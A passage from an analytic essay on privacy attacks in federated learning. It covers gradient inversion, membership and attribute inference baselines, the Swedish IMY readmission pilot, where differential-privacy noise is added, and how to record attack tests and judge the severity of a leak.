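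A generator can also fail on unfamiliar examples of a familiar class. In Du and colleagues' tests, a generator trained on ImageNet photographs did badly on paintings and cartoons of guitars. Carletti and colleagues note that nobody has systematically studied how closely the server's data must match the client's. It is therefore hard to say how often public photographs would be good enough.

Some attacks adjust the generator as well as z, so that they can produce images beyond its usual output. Du and colleagues ran one with a pretrained generator on an ordinary ResNet-18, and it recovered small images well after a single local step. Guo and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the whole type poses little threat. They based this on an attack that worked only on models with the sigmoid activation function, which few current models use.

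Their LPIPS scores, where lower is better, also show when a generator helps:

| Data | Local steps | Search over pixels | Search with a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.252 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 0.227 | 0.185 |

After one step, the update is a clean gradient, and using the generator made the score worse. After eight steps, the generator improved the score, but both attacks were well past the 0.1 that Du and colleagues treat as the limit of recognition. Part of the improvement may be that a realistic wrong picture scores better than a smeared one.

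Newer attacks use diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. Meng and colleagues observe that fine-tuning such a model for an attack still relies on knowing the distribution of the target data. In *GUIDE*, Carletti and colleagues use a diffusion model to clean up the output of another attack, whereas earlier work used one to generate the image from pure noise. The result is therefore based on what the other attack recovered, but the diffusion model may still invent the fine detail.

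Auxiliary knowledge does not guarantee a unique reconstruction. Badiya and colleagues started the same attack from different random points and got different images whose gradients were nearly identical to the client's. A generator rules out unrealistic candidates, but if two realistic ones remain, the server has little basis in the gradient for choosing the true one.

### How much the adversary could have guessed

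The random-noise test shows what the attack produces when the exposed value contains no information. Only an improvement over that result is evidence of a leak. Attacks on labels need the same comparison.

Suppose an invoice agency attacks a bank's default records and labels 900 of 1,000 firms correctly. Of the 1,000 firms, 800 repaid their loans. The agency already knew the outcomes for 40 other firms, and a model trained on those alone would have labelled 880 of the 1,000 correctly.

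| What the agency could have done instead | Accuracy | Apparent gain from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 40 points |
| Answer "repaid" every time | 80% | 10 points |
| Train a model on its 40 labelled firms | 88% | 2 points |

The attack is 90% accurate in every row, but only the last comparison accounts for everything the agency already had. In that comparison, information from the federation raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, or 20 more firms labelled correctly.

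Kang and colleagues used this third kind of comparison for model completion in neural networks. They gave the attacker between 40 and 400 labelled records. The gain was generally largest with 40 or 80, because extra labels improved the attacker's own model more than they improved the attack.

The baseline for attacks that need no labelled records is random guessing, which probably makes some of them look more effective than they are. Without using any labels or gradients, an agency could rank firms by their overdue invoices and would surely predict defaults better than chance.

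Reconstruction is harder to handle, because prior knowledge about images doesn't come as a number of labelled records. Valadi and colleagues' test with noisy copies of the true image gets around this by controlling how much of the true image x* shows through the random noise x₀:

x(α) = (1 − α) x₀ + α x*

The attacker starts with no information about the private image at α = 0 and with the private image itself at α = 1. If the gradient contains usable information, the attack should produce the same result from any starting image. It did so on the CIFAR-10 versions of Swin-T and SwinV2-T. On MaxViT-T, the LPIPS score worsened from 0.014 to 0.131 as the starting image became noisier, so the quality of the result came largely from the starting image. The smoothness penalty removes noise from any image, so the fact that the final images were still much cleaner than the starting ones does not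 show that the gradient helped.

Valadi and colleagues take this as support that prior knowledge can't add much when the gradient reveals little. However, the experiment tests the effect of a good starting point, whereas a generator also restricts every later step of the search. They accept that their conclusions don't cover attacks with learned priors. One such attack, GradViT, reconstructed 224 × 224 images from a vision transformer's gradients using normalisation statistics from another trained network.

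### When inference is only imputation

In an attribute inference attack, the adversary already knows most of a person's record and wants one sensitive value, such as their ethnicity. It could predict that value from the rest of the record, as statisticians do when they impute missing survey answers, but it also has a model trained on the complete record. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) examined how much the model adds to this prediction. Their experiments used conventionally trained models, but the same question applies to federated ones.

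A simple version of the attack tries each possible value in the record and keeps the one that makes the model most confident of the correct label. A better version multiplies that confidence by the probability that imputation gives to the value. They compared the better version with two methods that don't use the model:

| Value to infer | Most common answer | Imputation | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
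| Gender, census records | 52% | 59% | 64% |
| Race, census records | 78% | 82% | 83% |
| Gender, Texas hospital records | 62% | 66% | 68% |
| Ethnicity, Texas hospital records | 72% | 72% | 74% |

The attack inferred race with 83% accuracy, but imputation reached 82%. The simple version of the attack got race right only 6% of the time, far worse than giving everyone the most common answer. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that attacks of this kind succeed mainly by imputation. The only sizeable gap was on census gender, where the attack beat imputation by 5 percentage points.

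But imputation needs data to learn from, and they had given the adversary plenty. In another test, each method picked the 100 hospital patients it considered most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows how many of the 100 were, depending on how many similar records the adversary had:

| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Attack using the model's answers | 60 | 42 | 33 |
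| Attack using the model's internal values | 64 | 51 | 50 |

The third method looks for neurons whose activity correlates with the sensitive value. When the adversary had 5,000 records, this method found 2 more records with that value than imputation did, which is within the variation between runs. With only 50 records, it found twice as many as imputation. A small clinic in a horizontal federation is roughly in the second situation, since it has few records of its own and receives all the model's parameters.

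Jayaraman and Evans found that the attack posed about the same risk to people whether or not their records were in the training data, so contributing a record adds little risk. Differential privacy for individual records limits only that added risk, and training with it didn't stop the attack in their experiments.

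## What the classifications leave out

The adversary, phase, exposed value and auxiliary information describe how an attack works. People deciding whether to run a federation also need to know how likely the attack is to succeed in their system and how much harm it would do. In 2022, the Swedish privacy authority, IMY, had to advise on such a decision with little more information than a description of two attacks.

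### The Swedish readmission model

Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), the final report on the pilot, describes how each provider trains the same model on a table of its own patients, with columns such as sex, age and length of stay. After an agreed number of passes, both send their weights to a central server, which combines them and returns the result. The providers used no real patient data during the pilot.

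IMY examined whether this training would disclose one provider's patients to the other. It considered two attacks that each need only the trained global model and the attacker's own patient records.

In the membership attack, a provider runs records of its own patients and of invented ones through the global model, then trains a second model to tell the two groups apart by the outputs. It applies the second model to other possible patients and removes its own patients from the results. This works only if the two providers' patients are broadly similar. In the model inversion attack, the provider starts with a random patient record and changes the values until the predicted risk of readmission approaches 100%. IMY's report treats the resulting record as probably part of the training data.

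That last step doesn't follow. The model predicts readmission, so an invented, very frail patient could score near 100%, while a real patient who was never readmitted should score low. As described, the attack mostly reveals what a high-risk patient looks like. The membership attack is sounder, but several people may share the same sex, age and length of stay, so the attacker would still have to link the record to a person.

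The providers estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work. IMY's *English Summary* calls such an attack "possible, albeit cumbersome". IMY could not rule out that the training would give the providers access to each other's personal data, but added that this conclusion did not apply to every form of federated learning. The finding was a serious obstacle because patient data in Sweden are generally secret. IMY did not assess whether any exception would allow the disclosure.

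Later accounts of the pilot differ from IMY's report. Valadi and colleagues describe the concern as gradient inversion, but IMY named membership inference and model inversion. AI Sweden, the national AI centre that supported the pilot, writes in *LeakPro enables collaboration around sensitive data* (2025) that IMY found the probability of a leak impossible to assess, so the models themselves must count as personal data. IMY's written conclusion was narrower and applied only to this case.

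A classification would have helped IMY by drawing its attention to the exchanged weights. Brännvall, Linge and Östman observe in *Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning* that IMY dealt mainly with the final model, although the server could read every model update. Because there were only two participants, each provider could subtract its own contribution and recover the other's weights. Secure aggregation would have hidden each provider's weights from the server but not from the other provider. If the model began with a fully connected layer, some patient records might have been recoverable from the change in weights, although several local passes would have made this harder.

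IMY could not have used the four axes to work out how many patients an attacker would find, or how often the attacker would be wrong. Suppose a membership attack finds half the patients in the training data and wrongly names 5% of everyone else. In a test with equal numbers of people in and outside the data, 91% of those it names are in the data. If only 100 of 1,000 candidates are in the data, it names 50 of them and 45 others, so the figure falls to 53%. Brännvall and colleagues also say that membership attacks produce many false positives and work best on overfitted models, which have little practical use.

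Later guidance focuses on how likely a leak is. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, given all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. IMY's *Vidarebehandling av personuppgifter i vårdnadsärenden för att träna en AI-modell* (2025), on data from custody cases, lists the cost and time of identifying someone, current technology and its development among the relevant factors. By that standard, both the providers' estimate of two weeks' work and the value of the result to the attacker matter.

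The answer may also depend on who receives the model. In their presentation *LeakPro*, Forsgren and Brännvall (2026) of the Swedish institute RISE interpret recent EU decisions as requiring an assessment from the recipient's perspective. A hospital that has treated some of the same patients might recognise people a stranger could not.

In *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (2026), IMY still says only that a model may sometimes reproduce its training data, which can affect the legal assessment. The researcher Johan Östman recalls in an AI Sweden article (2025) that IMY felt it had to give "a guiding negative answer" because published research described such attacks. Östman's group concluded that each model needs its own test. According to the *LEAKPRO* project page of Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, the group and its partners have since built an open-source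 tool for such tests, which also covers federated learning.

### How the system runs

An attack's success depends on how often clients take part, how they train and which protections the operator has switched on. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such conditions matter for poisoning attacks. It leaves privacy attacks to future work, so its results are only indirect evidence about privacy.

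In one simulation, the server picked ten of 100 clients at random in each round. The clients had uneven data, different amounts of computing power and unreliable connections. Several attacks that plant a hidden trigger in the model had worked on almost every dataset under ideal conditions. Under these more practical conditions, their success depended heavily on the data and often fluctuated between rounds. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, one attack stayed effective while three others did much worse.

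Random selection would hinder some privacy attacks too. To subtract one global model from the next, an attacker with one phone needs it to be selected in two consecutive rounds. If the server picks a tenth of the phones each time, the chance of this is 1 in 100 for any given pair of rounds, so it would happen about ten times in 1,000 rounds. If an attack needed five particular rounds in a row, the chance would be 1 in 100,000.

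Chen, Zhao and colleagues also consider it realistic for an attacker to control 1% to 10% of the clients. In most of the PGLC tests, about 20% of the clients were attackers, who sabotaged the model to expose images of one class. That share would be a lot of devices in a federation of phones, but only two members in a federation of ten hospitals, and hospitals often train in every round. Random selection also does little to restrain a malicious server, which can choose the same client repeatedly.

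Differences between devices may also protect clients. Slower phones often make fewer passes over their data, so a server simulating a client's training can't assume that all clients used the same settings.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also compared nine industrial platforms. All nine offer FedAvg, but only four list secure aggregation, and the researchers conclude that most industrial platforms don't use it. Counting only secure aggregation understates how many platforms can protect updates. Three of the other five support homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation, in which several servers compute on data that none of them can read, and either method can hide individual updates. The remaining two, from Google and Microsoft, are simulators.

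A list of platforms also can't show how operators configure them. The table credits Google's simulator only with differential privacy, but *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) reports that Google's keyboard system combines noise with masked updates. A hospital could also install a platform that supports secure aggregation and leave that feature switched off. An assessment therefore has to record the settings of the running system.

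### Which adversary the noise protects against

Kang and colleagues' formula for leakage includes the protection the parties apply, but their table of attacks has no column for it. A column that listed only "differential privacy" would not be enough, because the same ε can protect against different adversaries depending on who adds the noise.

Capano and colleagues reviewed 22 systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy, and compared ways of producing the noise. Suppose 100 clients each send one number, and their sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 10 to reach the chosen ε:

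| Who adds the noise | Standard deviation in the sum | Whom it protects against | Who can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server, after reading the clients' numbers | 10 | Other clients and users of the result | The server |
| Each client, in full | 100 | The server, other clients and users | Nobody, within the limits set by ε |
| Each client, a small share, under encryption | 10 | The server, other clients and users | A server that gets around the encryption, or a large group of colluding clients |
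| A separate server that never sees the result | 10 | The main server, clients and users | The separate server, if someone gives it the result |
| Several servers together, in a multi-party computation | 10 | Each server, clients and users | Enough servers acting together |

The second row is so noisy because the variances of independent noise add up. If a hundred clients each add noise with a variance of 100, the total variance is 10,000, which is a standard deviation of 100. With a million clients, the noise would be 1,000 times as large as the sum requires. Capano and colleagues cite a Google system for collecting usage statistics in which each user added full noise. It failed to detect a common signal among a million users, despite billions of reports.

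In the third row, each client adds noise with a variance of only 1, which is too little to protect a number that the server sees individually. Colluding clients also weaken the protection, because they can subtract their own noise. If 50 of the 100 do so, the noise left in the sum has a standard deviation of 7.1 instead of 10. The clients can compensate by doubling the variance of every share of noise, but this makes the result noisier when nobody colludes. Capano and colleagues found that small shares were the most common choice, because each client can draw its own noise without resource-intensive cryptography.

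Encryption and noise also address different attacks. In the Swedish pilot, encrypting the weights on their way to the server would not have stopped either attack IMY considered, because both use the global model the providers receive.

Noise could have limited what that model revealed. IMY mentioned differential privacy as something to explore but did not examine it. Brännvall and colleagues measured its effect on accuracy for two other medical datasets, with conventional training. A logistic regression that predicted heart disease from eight patient attributes was 68.9% accurate without noise, 68.6% at ε = 10 and 67.3% at ε = 0.1. The accuracy of an image classifier for skin lesions fell from 64.7% to 41.5% at ε = 10. A small model for a patient table, like the one in the pilot, may therefore have kept most of its accuracy under strong protection. However, the heart-disease model had only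 ten parameters, so a larger network might have lost more accuracy.

### How serious a leak would be

The harm an attack would do depends on more than its probability of success, even when that probability is accurate. In AI Sweden's *LeakPro 2 expands successful AI privacy assessment tool* (2026), the project manager Fazeleh Hoseini asks whether an attack would expose one record or a whole database, and whether the people affected belong to a vulnerable group. The project's second phase is meant to measure both this harm and the success of attacks.

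The usual scores for reconstructed images don't measure how much private information a reconstruction reveals, because they count every pixel equally. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a car's number plate might fill 400 pixels, less than 1% of the picture. An attack that recovers the plate exactly identifies the car's owner, but if it blurs everything else with a mean squared error of 0.06, it scores 12.3 decibels, which most papers would report as a failure. Another attack that recovers everything except the plate, where the mean squared error is 0.1, scores 31 decibels, even though its reconstruction may identify nobody.

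Average accuracy can also mislead. For example, two membership attacks might target the same 10,000 people, half of whom are in the training data. The first identifies 50 members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, so it is right about 50.25% of the time, barely better than chance. The second is right 60% of the time but never certain about anyone. Average accuracy makes the second attack look more dangerous, but the first would do more harm if membership revealed that those 50 people had HIV.

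An assessment should therefore report what happens to the worst-affected people, how many there are and what an attacker would learn about them. In the readmission model, knowing that someone's record was in the training data is enough to reveal that they had heart failure. The number of false answers also matters, since a wrong match could lead an employer or insurer to treat a healthy person as ill. An attacker who can verify the results would make fewer such mistakes and could act on correct matches with more confidence.

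### Combinations nobody has tested

Readers can mistake a gap in a classification for evidence of safety. For example, Kang and colleagues' table lists no attacks by the feature-holding party on the other party's features, a threat they never tested.

Research on federated learning has concentrated on certain adversaries and kinds of data. The adversary is mainly the server in the gradient inversion work that Carletti and colleagues reviewed, and Shi and colleagues' scheme has no category for an honest-but-curious client. Chen, Zhao and colleagues observe that security tests rely heavily on simple image datasets and convolutional networks, while real systems also handle text and tables.

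Researchers have only recently studied some kinds of model, such as the object detectors that Valadi and colleagues tested in 2025. That same year, students supervised at AI Sweden produced one of the first studies to show that time-series forecasting models can leak information about individuals. The models leaked more when the training population was small. Such models have medical uses, such as predicting a stroke from brain signals. The first phase of LeakPro left out generative models because they were too complex, according to AI Sweden.

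A classification could fill each empty cell with one of four entries: an attack has worked, an attack has failed, a proof rules it out, or nobody has tried. An entry for a failure needs the attack's name and date, since a newer attack might succeed where an older one did not. An entry for a proof needs to state the proof's assumptions. For instance, Diana and colleagues' limit on isolating records applies to a single neuron, and their own attack avoids it by using two.

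### Recording tests as well as attacks

In defence of these classifications, a taxonomy is meant to organise attacks, and measuring risk is a separate task. The same membership attack might be harmless in a federation of soybean breeders and disastrous in one of HIV clinics, so severity depends partly on the setting. Kang and colleagues separate the two tasks, classifying attacks in a table and measuring leakage with a formula and a scoring scale.

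The reply is right about severity, but a classification should still include the conditions under which researchers tested an attack, because they are part of the evidence that the attack works. Published classifications also do more than organise attacks. Lyu and colleagues judge which attacks suit consumer federations, and Du and colleagues rank assumptions by how realistic they are. Readers will naturally use such judgements to assess risk.

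The four axes can stay as an index for finding attacks that might apply to a system. Each test of an attack would then have a longer record. The table fills one in for FedLeak, the improved search for matching images, and for the two-stage membership attack from NIST's genomics exercise:

| Entry | FedLeak | Two-stage membership attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Honest-but-curious server | Server that only submits queries, with help from one client |
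| Phase | Training | After local training |
| Exposed value | One client's update | Output probabilities of each client's model |
| Auxiliary information | No similar data or normalisation statistics | One client's membership list, plus relevant and external records |
| Data and model | Tissue images, ResNet10 | Soybean gene variants, convolutional network |
| How the clients trained | 12 steps on batches of 16, learning rate of 0.0001 | 100 passes over small datasets |
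| Average result | 13.6 decibels | 39 of 73 records assigned correctly, against about 19 by chance |
| Worst-affected records | Volunteers found a strong match for 20.4% of images | 6 of one client's 13 members found, with one false accusation |
| Noise | Stopped the attack at ε = 100 or below, together with another defence | No better than chance at ε = 10, where the model was barely useful |
| Hiding individual updates | Attack ineffective once the server saw only the sum of three updates | Not tested |
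| What a success would reveal | A picture of someone's tissue, without a name | Whether a record was used, which for patients could reveal a diagnosis |
| Main gap for the Swedish pilot | No test on patient tables | No test on patients or on a model trained to avoid overfitting |

Based on the first four rows, both attacks could apply to the readmission model. The server receives each provider's weights, and each provider can calculate the other's. Both providers can query the global model, and either could use its own patients as known members.

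The other rows are reasons not to apply the results to the Swedish providers. FedLeak's figures come from images, and the providers planned to limit the number of training passes to prevent overfitting, which probably helped the soybean attack. Each provider could get more relevant figures without sharing anything by training the model on data from half of its patients and checking how many of them an attack can tell apart from the other half.
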